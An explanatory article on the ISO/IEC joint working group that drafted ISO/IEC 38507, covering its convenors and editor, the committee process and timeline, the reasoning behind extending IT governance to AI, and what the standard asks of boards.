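# The convenors of the ISO/IEC joint working group on governance implications of AI (SC 42/JWG 1) and their standard, ISO/IEC 38507

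## What was the joint working group, and who led it?

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/JWG 1 was an international group of experts that wrote a single document, ISO/IEC 38507. The standard, published in April 2022, advises boards of directors and similar bodies on how to govern their organization's use of artificial intelligence. Yonosuke Harada of Japan convened the group, Gyeung-Min Kim of the Republic of Korea co-convened it, and Peter Brown of the United Kingdom edited the standard. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *ISO / IEC AI Workshop Series*, a slide deck from May 2022, lists all three in these roles and marks the group "Completed". Harada succeeded Janna Lingenfelder of Germany, whom short accounts tend to omit.

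### The committees above the group

The group's reference lists its parent bodies from the top down. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electrical and electronic technology) both publish voluntary international standards from Geneva. Their members are national bodies, one per country, such as BSI for the United Kingdom and DIN for Germany. Both organizations cover information technology, so they have run a joint committee for it, JTC 1, since 1987. JTC 1 divides its field among subcommittees, whose working groups draft the standards.

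SC 42 is JTC 1's subcommittee for AI. JTC 1 created it at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired it from the start, and ISO now lists his term as running to the end of 2027. SC 40 is the subcommittee for IT service management and IT governance, including the ISO/IEC 38500 series on how organizations direct and control their use of IT.

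SC 42 explained in its deck that it joined with SC 40 because a standard on how boards should govern AI needs both kinds of knowledge. The arrangement is not unusual. SC 42 has also formed a joint group with SC 7, the subcommittee for software and systems engineering, to write about testing AI systems, and by November 2024 JTC 1 was listing convenors for five joint groups other than JWG 1.

A joint group needs one committee to administer it, and SC 42 took that role. At its October 2018 plenary in Sunnyvale, California, SC 42 had supported the AI governance project on condition that it held the administrative lead. The number 38507, though, belongs to SC 40's series, and the standard's title places it under "Governance of IT".

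### Boards and managers

SC 40's work depends on a distinction between a governing body and management. IADC Lexicon's *Governing Body*, using wording from a 2014 ISO/IEC vocabulary for information security, defines the governing body as the person or group "accountable for the performance and conformance of the organization". Performance here means roughly how well the organization does, and conformance means whether it meets its obligations. In many companies the governing body is the board of directors, but it doesn't have to be. ISO/IEC (2015), the second edition of ISO/IEC 38500, lists owners, partners and executive managers among its possible members.

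Management runs the organization within the direction that the governing body sets. In a bank considering AI to assess loan applications, for example, the board approves the bank's strategy and decides how much risk to accept. The chief executive and staff choose, buy and operate a credit-scoring system. Under ISO/IEC 38507 (ISO/IEC, 2022), choosing a particular AI system should be a management decision, made in light of the board's guidance. The board stays accountable for the result and cannot delegate that accountability. Under ISO 37000, the general standard on governing organizations (ISO, 2021), the board also holds management to account. Governing and managing are separate roles, but in a small firm one owner may fill both.

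ISO/IEC 38507 takes its governance vocabulary from the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 38500. ISO and IEC withdrew that edition in February 2024, but its definitions still apply to ISO/IEC 38507 because the group cited the edition by year.

### What the leaders could and could not decide

JTC 1 follows the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organizations' shared rulebook, and its own supplement to them. The *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a later edition of that supplement than the group would have used. ISO also has a guide for new convenors, the *Getting started toolkit*, but the Directives and the supplement override it.

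A convenor leads the working group and tries to bring its experts to a text they can all accept, and a co-convenor shares that work. In the joint group on AI testing, the convenor comes from SC 42 and the co-convenor from the partner subcommittee, SC 7. Kim may similarly have come from SC 40, but JTC 1 lists Kim as co-convenor without linking the post to SC 40 or SC 42.

Editors in ISO prepare the first working draft and later drafts, run editing meetings, and check the text against the drafting rules and related standards. The editor, the convenor and the rest of the group judge together when a draft is ready to go to the subcommittee. Editors have real influence, because how they word a meeting's conclusions partly shapes what those conclusions are. But if an editor departs from what the group agreed, commenters will object in the next round.

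Leaders also hold their posts at the subcommittee's pleasure. SC 42 confirms convenors for limited terms and reappoints editors at its plenaries.

None of these posts carries a vote. Votes belong to countries, one each, and IEC (2021) confirms, in its answers to questions about the Directives, that only participating members (P-members) may cast them. P-members are the national bodies that take on a duty to vote and to work on drafts, while observing members may attend and comment. In December 2020, SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members, according to an archived copy of ISO's committee page.

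A draft then goes through several rounds of review and voting by those members, which ISO (2022) describes in its monthly update. The committee studies the committee draft until its members reach consensus. The draft international standard then needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and a final draft goes to a confirming vote. A project's leaders have only partial control even over its scope. According to IEC, the committee's secretary decides whether a change of scope is significant, in consultation with the convenor or project leader, and a P-member that disagrees can appeal when the draft comes to a ballot.

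Consensus is slow even on basic matters. The experts in SC 42's working group on foundational standards spent more time on the definition of "AI system" than on anything else in their terminology standard, because people from different backgrounds saw it differently. *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #5* (2021), a Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) report on a session where Harada was one of the two speakers, describes SC 42 as tending to reject any proposal that looks like a country's own intellectual property, and as wary of measures that would favour particular countries. The report does not attribute individual answers, and its evidence is insiders' testimony rather than voting records, but it suggests that a convenor would struggle to push through a national agenda unnoticed.

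### From proposal to disbandment

JTC 1's committee history gives no date for the decision to create the group, but it was probably made in the winter of 2018–19, between SC 42's second and third plenaries. In October 2018 SC 42 was still discussing a "proposed" joint group. On 12 February 2019 IEC was already publicising a coming standard for boards and executives, and in April the experts held their first face-to-face meeting, in Dublin, during the third plenary.

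At Dublin SC 42 set a timetable:

| Stage | Target date |
|---|---|
| Committee draft | 27 April 2020 |
| Draft international standard | 16 November 2020 |
| Final draft | 2 August 2021 |
| Publication | 22 November 2021 |

These are targets, and listing them as events in a chronology would be a mistake. DS, the Danish national body, has a catalogue entry for the draft international standard, so the draft certainly existed. But the entry has no date, and JTC 1 never added the actual dates to its own list.

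There is one hint that the project fell behind schedule. Harada spoke to JDLA's study group on 24 November 2020, eight days after the target date for the draft international standard, and JDLA's report of the discussion describes the project as having "just started". That cannot be literally true, since the group had met in Dublin nineteen months earlier, and the wording may come from loose note-taking or an error in translation from Japanese. Still, it is an odd way to describe a text about to go to national bodies for a vote.

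The standard was published on 8 April 2022, according to IEC's web store entry for ISO/IEC (2022), about four and a half months after the target date. The pandemic is the most obvious possible cause. SC 42 had planned for its subgroups to meet in person at its plenaries and by teleconference in between, but from April 2020 it held every plenary online until after the standard was out. The group could therefore have met in person at only two SC 42 plenaries, Dublin and Tokyo (October 2019). However, JTC 1 gives no reason for the delay, and a delay of a few months on a three-year project may not need a special explanation.

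Within weeks, at its ninth plenary from 18 to 29 April 2022, SC 42 disbanded JWG 1 on the ground that the group had completed and published ISO/IEC 38507. This was an ordinary ending, as IEC's answers to questions about the Directives allow a committee to disband a working group that has finished its programme of work.

iTeh Standards' online catalogue page, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/JWG 1*, still lists the group's full title and its one standard without mentioning that the group has closed. Such entries are best read as a record of who drafted the standard. JTC 1's list of officers from November 2024 is a better guide to the group's current status, and it lists the leaders of JWG 1 as former officers.

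The joint working group no longer exists, but BSI still lists its standard, ISO/IEC (2022), as current. SC 42 is now responsible for the standard, and iTeh also lists SC 40 as a "parallel committee". Users who want changes raise them with their national body. If the two subcommittees decided to revise the standard, they would have to give the work to another group or set up a new one.

### The people in the posts

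JTC 1 lists two former convenors of JWG 1, Lingenfelder and Harada, without dates. Harada held the post by November 2020 and was still the convenor on record when the group closed, so Lingenfelder almost certainly came first and may well have led the Dublin meeting. The group's two listed secretaries, Sobhi Mahmoud and Katharina Sehnert, also came from the German national body, which suggests that Germany supplied both the convenor and the secretaries early on. Lingenfelder was also the liaison officer to SC 42 from ISO's blockchain committee.

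Harada is the best documented of the leaders. The May 2022 slides list him as an honorary professor at the Institute of Information Security in Japan, and JDLA had listed him at the same institute eighteen months earlier. He spoke publicly for the group at least twice. At the JDLA session he presented AI governance as an extension of IT governance, and at SC 42's first public workshop, in May 2022, he introduced the finished standard. The workshop slides still list him as convenor, although SC 42 had disbanded the group a few weeks earlier.

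Kim, whom JTC 1 lists under the Korean national body, was also editor of ISO/IEC 5259-5 in May 2022. That standard covers data quality governance and is part of a series on data for analytics and machine learning. It was then a working draft in SC 42's working group on data. JWG 1 was finishing its own governance text at about the same time, though nothing in SC 42's deck connects the two projects beyond Kim's name.

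Brown has the longest documented tenure. SC 42 reappointed him as editor of ISO/IEC 38507 in October 2019 and again in October 2020, and he was still editor when the standard was published. He may have been editor from the start. SC 42's note on the October 2018 plenary is terse and ungrammatical, but it reads as if SC 40 had proposed an editor and SC 42 was willing to affirm the choice once it had the administrative lead. The note does not name the person. If it was Brown, the editor came from the IT governance side, which would fit the standard's place in SC 40's series.

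SC 42's documents otherwise give only his country, not his employer or profession. Peter Brown is a common name, so matching him to a biography by name alone would be a guess.

In its foreword, ISO/IEC 38507 attributes the text to SC 40 and SC 42 jointly and names no individual. Brown wrote up the drafts and Harada led the group through at least the last year and a half, but neither fact shows that either man was responsible for a particular clause. Determining who proposed what would require the group's working drafts and the national bodies' comments on them.

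## Why did the group build AI governance on IT governance?

Harada explained the group's reasoning in a talk to the Japan Deep Learning Association's study group on 24 November 2020. He argued that AI is technically built on IT, so a framework for governing AI could extend the one that boards already had for IT. He added that AI also needed something new, a way to establish trust in management, because countries differ over the ethics of AI. Extending IT governance is well justified, though the technical reason is not the best one for doing so. His argument for adding a way to establish trust is weaker.

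JDLA had started the study group in July 2020 to spend a year examining which forms of governance could help build trustworthy AI. Its account of the session is a reconstruction translated from Japanese, so it is more reliable for the outline of Harada's argument than for his exact words.

### IT governance before AI

Harada began with the history of computers in business. Companies had used them since the 1960s, but by 2000 they depended on them, and the Year 2000 problem had shown managers that a software fault could threaten a whole business. In a longer account in the newsletter of the Information Technology Standards Commission of Japan (ITSCJ, 2026), he adds the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, large leaks of personal data, and ransomware. He says companies responded by treating IT like any other resource that top management has to answer for. He calls this IT governance, which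 means weighing the benefits and drawbacks of IT together, with an emphasis on accountability.

Auditors worked on IT governance before the standards committees did. In 1996, ISACA, an international association for IT audit and governance professionals, and its research arm published the first edition of COBIT (Control Objectives for Information and related Technology). COBIT began as an audit framework, and later editions extended it to control, then to management, and finally to the governance of IT across an enterprise.

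ISO/IEC 38500 followed in 2008. JDLA traces the standard to the corporate governance work of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and describes it as a framework for self-regulation. The standard sets out principles and lets the board decide how to apply them. In his ITSCJ article, Harada says this is meant to preserve each organization's freedom. He also dates the standard to 2007, which may be when it was drafted. *IT ガバナンスの国際標準化（ISO/IEC38500 シリーズ）の最新動向とその取組み* (力, 2017), a seminar talk by a member of SC 40's working group on IT governance, gives 2008 for the first edition and 2015 for the revision.

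In the standard's model, a board repeatedly evaluates, directs and monitors. ISO/IEC's *Governance of IT for the organization* (2023), the final draft of the third edition, defines "evaluate" as "consider and make informed judgements" and "direct" as "communicate desired purposes and outcomes". Monitoring means checking whether those outcomes are achieved. This cycle operates above plan-do-check-act, the older cycle that managers use for day-to-day work.

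Suppose a company with 2,000 employees has an ageing payroll system. The board evaluates management's three options: keep the system, replace it or hand payroll to an outside firm. It weighs the cost of each against the risk of paying people late, then directs management to replace the system within a fixed budget and without missing a payday. Management chooses the supplier, tests the software and runs the changeover, while the board monitors reports on errors, spending and complaints. If overtime payments are wrong two months running, the board evaluates again and may tell management to halt the rollout.

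ISO/IEC 38500's first two editions also gave boards six principles to apply as they went round the cycle. For the payroll system, they would lead to questions like these:

| Principle | A question the board might ask |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for the changeover, and can that person stop it? |
| Strategy | Will the system still suit the company if it hires abroad? |
| Acquisition | Does the case for buying rest on a sound analysis of cost and risk? |
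| Performance | Does the system pay people correctly and on time? |
| Conformance | Does it comply with tax, employment and privacy law? |
| Human behaviour | Can payroll staff and employees actually use it? |

### The argument for extending it to AI

Harada told the study group that businesses had spread their use of AI since 2010, and that problems had surfaced which conventional IT governance handled badly. He therefore accepted that AI needed a new framework. His argument for building it on the old one, and then adding to it, runs as follows:

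1. AI rests technically on IT.
2. AI governance can therefore extend IT governance, with changes for AI's particular characteristics.
3. IT governance relies on managers regulating themselves, through accountability and transparency.
4. Views on the ethics of AI vary with each country's economic and cultural background.
5. AI governance therefore also needs a framework for establishing trust in management.

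JDLA doesn't record who decided to extend IT governance, and the group may have inherited the decision. SC 40 was already involved in the project when the experts first met in Dublin. According to Harada's ITSCJ article, before the work on AI, committees had used ISO/IEC 38500 as the base for standards on governing information security (ISO/IEC 27014) and data (ISO/IEC 38505-1).

### Is AI's dependence on IT a good enough reason?

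AI's technical dependence on IT is not enough by itself to show that both can be governed in the same way. An AI tool that ranks job applicants may run on the same servers as the payroll system and still need different controls.

A better reason for the extension is that the evaluate-direct-monitor cycle concerns who decides and who answers for the result, and doesn't depend on how the software works. The board in the payroll example could likewise weigh the case for the hiring tool, set limits on its use and check what happens to applicants. The group took the same position in its finished standard. JSA's *AI（人工知能）の利活用が組織のガバナンスに与える影響* (2026), the Japanese edition of ISO/IEC 38507, states in its introduction that what matters is the governance people carry out, not the technology itself. It also likens AI to other powerful tools, whose use brings new risks and responsibilities.

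This argument covers almost anything a board might buy and gives the board little idea of what to look for in AI. Slides from the May 2022 workshop of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 describe AI as raising concerns "beyond those of traditional IT systems". A machine learning system's results can vary with its training data, so choosing that data becomes an extra process for the organization to manage. Jochen Friedrich of IBM, who spoke in the same workshop session as Harada, pointed out that regulators have traditionally checked a product when it goes on the market, but an AI system may keep learning or receive updates while it is in operation. Payroll software that calculates overtime correctly in March should still do so in June unless someone changes it, but a hiring tool that retrains on new applications may start giving different results, and a board that monitors it once a year could miss the change.

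ISACA has since attempted a similar extension with COBIT. It published a white paper that applies COBIT's domains to the stages of an AI system's life, using an AI customer service tool as an example and covering bias, legal compliance and maintaining performance. ISACA's *Providing information on AI governance* (2025), a review from the association's Tokyo chapter, praises the paper but finds it somewhat abstract as guidance on AI, because COBIT covers IT in general. The same seems roughly true of ISO/IEC 38500. IT governance gives a board a sound starting point, but someone still has to write the guidance specific to AI. Harada's second step allows for this, and the group included a clause on how AI differs from other IT.

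### Why would AI need trust as well?

Harada's claim that countries see AI differently is plausible, and participants in the discussion after the talks gave examples. They reported that China understands governance as close to governing, and had brought a proposal in line with its national strategy to an earlier SC 42 plenary. They also said that some Europeans are averse to describing AI in human terms, so anyone discussing AI with Europeans should take care not to provoke anxiety. ISACA's *Reflections on AI governance* (2026) likewise attributes differences between China, the United States and Europe to politics, economics and culture. These are the impressions of specialists in Japan, not survey results, and the European example is about language more than ethics, but few people would dispute that countries see AI differently.

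JDLA's account doesn't explain why such differences should make accountability and transparency insufficient, but the reason may be that disclosure can't settle disagreements about what is fair. Everyone agrees that paying staff the wrong amount is bad, so outsiders can judge a company by the payroll errors it publishes. But if a company published everything about its hiring tool, people in one country might still think the tool fair while people in another did not. The company would therefore also need people to trust its managers' judgement.

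This argument is reasonable, but it has at least two problems. Countries also disagree about privacy, and IT governance handles that through its conformance principle, which requires a company to follow the law wherever it operates. If that works for personal data, Harada would need to explain why it fails for AI. Friedrich takes a similar view in his workshop slides, where he says that law sets values and standards provide technical ways to meet legal requirements.

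Trust is also not obviously an alternative to accountability, because people usually come to trust managers for explaining their decisions and answering for their mistakes. JDLA doesn't record what a framework for trust would contain beyond this. In translation, "trust in management" could mean trust in the managers themselves or in the way they manage.

Harada's later presentations rely on other reasons. In his May 2022 slides, he approaches governance through ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and asks whether using AI creates a new source of risk. In the ITSCJ article, he describes the AI standard as IT governance applied to AI and does not mention trust, though he may have lacked space, since the article covers three standards in three pages. He has kept repeating the part of the 2020 argument that presents AI governance as an extension of IT governance.

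### Where ISO 37000 fits

ISO/IEC 38500, the standard on governing IT, came before ISO 37000, the general standard on governing organizations, and Harada credits it with prompting ISO to write the general one. When he spoke in November 2020, ISO had 26 governance-related projects under way and planned to publish ISO 37000 in the second half of 2021. SC 42 aimed to publish ISO/IEC 38507 in the same half-year, so the group was writing its standard on AI while another committee was still finishing the general standard.

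ISO 37000 sets three outcomes for good governance (effective performance, responsible stewardship and ethical behaviour) and eleven principles that support them. In a talk, Harada listed five of the principles as foundational (purpose, value generation, strategy, oversight and accountability) and six as enabling (stakeholder engagement, leadership, data and decisions, risk governance, social responsibility and sustainability). Only strategy appears under the same name among the six principles of the older IT standard.

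IT governance is one domain within this wider field, and Harada argues that AI governance extends it. The wider field matters to his point about ethics because ISO 37000 makes ethical behaviour an outcome for the whole organization, whereas none of ISO/IEC 38500's original six principles mentions ethics by name. A board that took that outcome seriously would have to consider the ethics of its hiring tool even without a framework specific to AI. ISO and IEC later aligned the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 38500 with ISO 37000, too late for the group to use.

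### What the discussion added

The unattributed points in the discussion are not necessarily Harada's, because the other speaker, Ryoichi Sugimura (杉村) of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, also had inside knowledge of SC 42. Sugimura lists himself as Japan's representative to the subcommittee in *AI国際標準化の不思議*, a set of slides on international AI standardization.

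Participants asked how far an organization's responsibility for AI should extend. The answer was to start from existing arrangements such as contracts and, where those leave responsibility unclear, to give management a standard for working out its share. For the time being, the standards work defined responsibility company by company. This follows naturally from starting with IT governance, which addresses one board at a time, but it fits AI services badly. A shop's chatbot may use a model from a second company on servers owned by a third, and no single board is responsible for the whole service. Participants acknowledged that standards would eventually have to look beyond the individual company. The group's final text partly does this by including relationships with any party that provides or uses the system in the "use of AI".

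Another concern was timing. Some officials at NIST, the US standards agency, reportedly preferred to wait because AI was changing so fast that an early standard would probably soon become irrelevant. JDLA records no direct reply, but participants described publication as only a starting point, after which a standard keeps changing as people around the world use it. Building on IT governance also partly answers the concern, since guidance on who decides and who is accountable should go out of date more slowly than guidance on techniques. NIST itself didn't wait long. Its AI risk management framework was on the programme of SC 42's workshop in May 2022.

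Participants also discussed who should write such standards and how binding they should be. JTC 1 is a technical body, and they thought it would need people from business and many academic fields, including some who could mediate between engineers and everyone else. They also wanted case studies from private companies, and cited the example of cybersecurity standards, whose drafters had collected insurers' views. They accepted that guidelines do not bind companies. Under the OECD's "comply or explain" approach, a company either follows a guideline or explains why it has not. Drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, participants argued that AI governance should include both enforceable law and softer instruments such as international standards.

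Finally, participants expected that boards with a governance framework would soon want to know how well they were following it. SC 40 was already drafting a standard for assessing IT governance, since published as ISO/IEC 38503, and participants thought AI would soon need a similar one. They assumed it would use a maturity model, a scale for rating how developed an organization's practices are. The assessor would examine how a company manages its AI services and how it governs them. Insurers might then consult the standard when assessing accidents. More companies would also set up departments to evaluate AI governance, and their staff would need to understand the business as well as the technology.

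## What does ISO/IEC 38507 ask of a board?

Under ISO/IEC 38507, a board should answer for everything its organization does with AI and check whether policies written for human staff and ordinary software still work. Nearly all of this is advice. Managers still choose and run particular systems.

ISO/IEC 38507, *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2022), usually uses "should", which marks a recommendation in ISO drafting, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. Clause 4, however, contains a "shall" that requires readers to follow the concepts of governance and organizational decision-making in Annex A, a four-page overview that refers to existing standards. The contents list marks this annex as normative, which makes it part of the standard's provisions rather than background material. JSA kept the label in the Japanese edition, while introducing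 the standard as advice based on high-level principles.

This "shall" has limited force because ISO standards are voluntary and the annex seems to prescribe a way of thinking about governance more than a list of tasks. A customer or a regulator could require a company to follow the standard, but the obligation would then come from the contract or the law.

The free preview of ISO/IEC 38507 stops early in clause 5, and an Irish standards shop sells the full text for €172 before tax. The main public sources for the later clauses are the contents list, Harada's workshop slides and law firms' summaries, the most detailed of which is CMS's *Governance of AI by organisations*.

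### Scope and definitions

ISO/IEC 38507 is for any organization, public or private, regardless of its size or how much it depends on data. The group wrote it mainly for boards, but also for executives, auditors, policymakers, outside specialists and service providers.

"Use of AI" covers both building and applying an AI system, at any stage of the system's life, in pursuit of the organization's aims. A bank that buys a credit-scoring service therefore uses AI just as much as the company that built it. A note limits the term to activities that can have governance implications. That would presumably include a decision to train a model on customers' bank records, but not how a programmer names the model's variables.

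Oversight means monitoring how the organization carries out its policies and manages the resulting tasks, products and services, "in order to adapt to changes in internal or external circumstances". By this definition, a board does little oversight if it receives an annual report on AI and files it without considering whether anything needs to change.

The group took its definition of risk from ISO 31000, the risk management standard. Risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. Risk appetite is the "amount and type of risk" that an organization is willing to pursue or retain. The word "type" is useful because a shop might accept software that sometimes misjudges the demand for umbrellas but refuse software that sometimes misidentifies shoplifters, even if both made mistakes equally often.

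### Clause 4: the board stays accountable

Clause 4 starts from the accountability that boards already had. Because they cannot delegate it, they should consider the implications of any new technology. They should also be able to show stakeholders that their policies are good enough. ISO/IEC says responsibility for introducing AI "is not new" in this respect.

The new problem may be that existing arrangements stop working. The standard's example is an instruction to "defer credit repayment until after the holidays". A colleague in the loans department would know what this meant, but an AI system might need someone to specify which holidays, which customers and what date. Policies written for people routinely rely on common sense in this way, so a board that lets software do the same work has to find the gaps that staff used to fill without noticing.

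The example is somewhat dated, because the language models of 2026 can usually interpret such a phrase about as well as a clerk. But a model may act on one plausible reading when the bank intended another, so the board still has a problem, though a different one.

The group listed other ways in which AI can disrupt existing governance. A learning system may change faster than the people checking its compliance can keep up. Staff may accept a system without considering its bias, or what it will do inside a larger system that is already complicated. Automation may eliminate jobs and cause the organization to lose knowledge, though it can also relieve people of dull or dangerous work. Not using AI is also a risk, because competitors may use it to sell or operate better. AI can also reduce some risks. For example, security guards who watch screens for rare events make mistakes, and AI working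 alongside them can catch some of these. The board should lower its risk assessment where that is justified.

The board should inform itself about AI "in general terms" so that it can give managers useful guidance. Directors need to understand what AI could contribute to the strategy, whom it could harm and what new obligations it could bring. They don't need to compare suppliers' models, since choosing tools is a management decision. They should also treat AI as part of the organization's risk appetite, and the organization should be willing to change or abandon a project.

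The board's accountability extends to decisions made through AI. It should take responsibility for these itself "rather than attributing responsibility to the AI system". The same paragraph contains a warning against anthropomorphising AI by unduly crediting it with human traits such as judging or moralizing. The group doesn't spell out the connection, but directors who say the system "judged" a loan applicant are closer to holding the system responsible for the refusal.

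Directors can face penalties, removal from office or legal action when poor diligence, training or oversight allows something to go wrong. These consequences come from the law, shareholders or whoever else can hold the board to account, not from the standard itself.

The board should then make sure that its own practices suit the specific uses of AI in the organization. Four of them may need review:

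- Direction, meaning the policies, strategy, resources and codes of ethics with which the board steers the use of AI.
- Oversight, which includes assessing whether AI is worth having, whether it fits the risk appetite, and whether managers are implementing and measuring it properly.
- Evaluation of conditions inside and outside the organization, of the results so far, and of how well the governance itself is working.
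- Reporting, to show stakeholders that the people accountable for AI are governing it effectively.

The first three correspond roughly to the direct, monitor and evaluate tasks of ISO/IEC 38500, although assessing AI's value could belong under either oversight or evaluation. Reporting to stakeholders is the clearest addition. The later revision of ISO/IEC 38500 made a similar change, adding engagement with stakeholders to the three tasks, according to Harada's ITSCJ article.

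A board may also lack the skills for all this. ISO/IEC 38507 suggests that it train its members, review the use of AI more often, update the criteria for monitoring the organization and its surroundings, make sure someone represents the concerns of staff, and create or strengthen subcommittees on strategy, risk, audit or ethics. These steps are optional. The owner of a ten-person firm doesn't need an ethics subcommittee, but could easily review the firm's AI tools every three months instead of once a year.

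Accountability covers the whole life of a system, from the first look at its possible impacts to its decommissioning. A bank that switches off a credit-scoring system, for example, still has to decide what happens to the customer data in it and check whether any of its staff still know how to assess a loan. In his slides for the workshop of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, Harada adapted a figure from the standard to show a "governance gating process" along the life cycle. Such gates are normally points where a project needs approval to continue.

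Clause 4 ends with a list of mistakes that organizations make with new technologies. These mistakes include using the technology everywhere without planning or training, and failing to protect information against attackers who use AI to find weaknesses. Perhaps the most basic mistake is leaving AI out of the organization's existing governance.

### Clause 5: how AI differs from other IT

Harada's slides describe clause 5 as a technical baseline that is not meant for engineers. The group identified three differences between AI and other IT that matter to a board.

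AI can automate decisions. It can also solve problems by learning from data instead of following rules written by a person. In conventional loan software, a programmer might write a rule to refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income, and an auditor could read the rule and object to it. A machine learning system builds a model from past loans and applies it to new applicants, so there may be no such rule to read. Finally, AI can adapt as its surroundings change, in ways nobody coded or necessarily foresaw. A hiring tool might do this when it retrains on new applications.

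Of the three, decision automation gets the most pointed advice. An AI system may go from presenting options to carrying out an action with no human involved, and ISO/IEC 38507 says that this possibility "should be a major consideration for the governing body". With the deferred repayments, for example, if the system only lists the accounts it would change, a clerk can notice that it has the wrong holiday. If it changes the accounts itself, the first person to notice may be a customer with an unexpected bill, and by then the same error may have affected thousands of others. Having a clerk check the list doesn't guarantee that errors are caught, though, because someone who approves 500 suggestions a day may not be reading them.

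According to CMS, how much oversight an AI system needs depends on factors such as its intended use, the type of AI, the expected benefits, the new risks and how far the organization has got with implementation. A system that refuses loans would need much more oversight than a spelling checker.

The rest of the clause covers the AI ecosystem, the benefits of AI and the constraints on its use. Harada's slides mention competitive advantage, lower costs and better customer satisfaction as benefits. CMS presents the constraints together with the policy advice in clause 6, and a board would probably deal with them together too.

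### A worked example: scrapping faulty parts

Modern AI systems usually express a prediction as a probability. One example in clause 5 is a "97 % probability" that a part does not meet the quality requirements. The illustration that follows uses invented figures.

Suppose a factory's AI system gives that score to 1,000 parts in a month, and the score is accurate, so 97 of every 100 such parts are faulty. If the system automatically scraps all 1,000, the factory throws away about 30 good parts.

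Whether that matters depends on what the parts are worth. If a sound part is worth €200, the average waste is 0.03 × €200 = €6 per part scrapped, or €6,000 for the thousand. An inspector who charged €10 per part and found every sound one would cost €10,000, so automatic scrapping is cheaper. If a sound part is worth €2,000, the waste rises to €60,000 and inspection is cheaper. On these assumptions, inspection saves money whenever it costs less per part than 3% of a sound part's value.

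The board has no reason to discuss individual parts. It could set a general rule, for instance that software may scrap stock without a person's approval as long as the expected waste of good stock stays below €10,000 a month. The work would then divide as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether software may scrap parts without a person's approval | Board |
| How much waste of sound parts is acceptable | Board |
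| Which system to buy | Management |
| The score above which the system scraps a part | Management, within the board's limit |
| How to check that the scores remain accurate | Management |
| Whether the results justify keeping the rule | Board |

The threshold score is the hardest item to assign to either the board or management, because it determines how many good parts the factory destroys, even though it looks like a technical setting. The board can reasonably leave the score to management only if it has first said how much waste it will accept.

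The calculation also depends on the scores staying accurate. Managers might inspect a random 100 of the condemned parts each month before scrapping the rest, expecting to find about three sound ones. If they found 15, the scores would probably no longer be accurate, perhaps because the factory had changed its steel supplier. At €200 a part, scrapping sound parts would then waste about €30,000 a month, three times the board's limit. Managers should in that case stop the automatic scrapping and tell the board.

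By the same arithmetic, if a bank rejected 1,000 loan applicants with a 97% predicted chance of default, about 30 of them would have repaid. But these mistakes would harm the applicants as well as the bank, and the law may entitle them to an explanation. A board couldn't decide whether to review the rejections just by comparing the cost of a review with the profit on 30 loans.

### Clause 6: policies for using AI

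Clause 6 turns these questions into policy. It runs to about twelve pages, roughly half of them on risk. Michalsons, another law firm that has summarized the standard, says the document covers most of the governance measures an organization would ordinarily have for other IT. Harada's adaptation of another of the standard's figures shows the board setting principles for the use of AI and overseeing the outcomes. Five policy areas fall under that oversight: decision-making, data use, culture and values, compliance, and risk.

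CMS reports that policies should identify who is accountable, individually and collectively, in a chain of responsibility that suits the context. Policies should also provide for enough human oversight, and people using AI should be trained and know how to raise concerns. In the factory, a worker who sees good parts in the scrap bin needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority to stop the machine.

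The board's rule about scrapping parts automatically fits naturally in the policy on decision-making. Annex A gives background on organizational decision-making more generally. A useful policy would list which decisions software may make alone, which need a person's approval, and which should not involve software at all.

CMS says the organization should use data for the correct purpose and protect sensitive data. The organization should also state its assumptions about the data, assess beforehand whether the data are available, suitable and good enough, and look for bias. A description of the system's data, algorithms and models would help show that the organization is using it as intended. If the factory had trained its system only on parts from the day shift, these checks should reveal that before the night shift's parts start going into the bin.

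A separate ISO/IEC standard, *Data quality governance framework* (2025), now gives boards more on this subject. Kim was editing it when JWG 1 closed. It is meant to help governing bodies direct and oversee data quality throughout the life of the data, and it leaves detailed management and process requirements to other parts of its series.

The policy on culture and values deals with things an organization may never have written down. The board shapes the culture, but CMS explains that much of it is implicit in how staff behave. A loan officer may give a customer in hospital an extra month to pay because that is how the bank treats people, though no manual says so. Software that replaces the officer won't necessarily do the same. The advice is therefore to keep people involved to monitor and correct the system. CMS also notes that AI can expose bias and discrimination in human decisions. An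 organization might set up an ethics review board, or a board for culture and values, to supervise all this.

ISO/IEC 38507 defines compliance obligations to include requirements that an organization chooses to accept as well as those it must meet. A company that publicly adopts a code of practice on AI therefore takes on new obligations, and the board should ensure that someone keeps track of them. Arguably, a company that commits itself to ISO/IEC 38507 also takes on the standard's recommendations as obligations.

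The section on risk goes from risk appetite and risk management to objectives, sources of risk and controls. Once the board has set the risk appetite, managers can look for anything that might push the organization outside it. CMS lists unwanted bias, cyber-threats and a lack of AI expertise among the new sources of risk. A lack of expertise is a weakness in the organization, so buying a better model would not fix it.

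Controls are the measures that keep risk within the appetite. For the factory, they could include the monthly sample, human approval for expensive parts and a way to switch off automatic scrapping. CMS's summary referred readers who wanted help with AI risk to a proposed standard, which ISO and IEC have since published as *Guidance on risk management* (2023). The guidance describes how organizations that develop, supply or use AI can build risk management into their work, and is better suited to the managers who design the controls. The board's job is to set the limits and find out whether the controls are keeping the organization within them.

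## How has the standard been received and used?

National standards bodies in at least six countries have adopted ISO/IEC 38507, and lawyers and academics have written about it approvingly. However, there appears to be no published survey or case study of a board applying it. Most of the attention has gone to ISO/IEC 42001, a later standard that organizations can be certified against.

### National editions

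An Irish standards shop's entry for ISO/IEC 38507 lists six national editions:

| Country | Edition |
|---|---|
| Australia | AS ISO/IEC 38507:2022 |
| Norway | NS-ISO/IEC 38507:2022 |
| United Kingdom | BS ISO/IEC 38507:2022 |
| India | IS/ISO/IEC 38507:2022 |
| Netherlands | NEN-ISO/IEC 38507:2022 |
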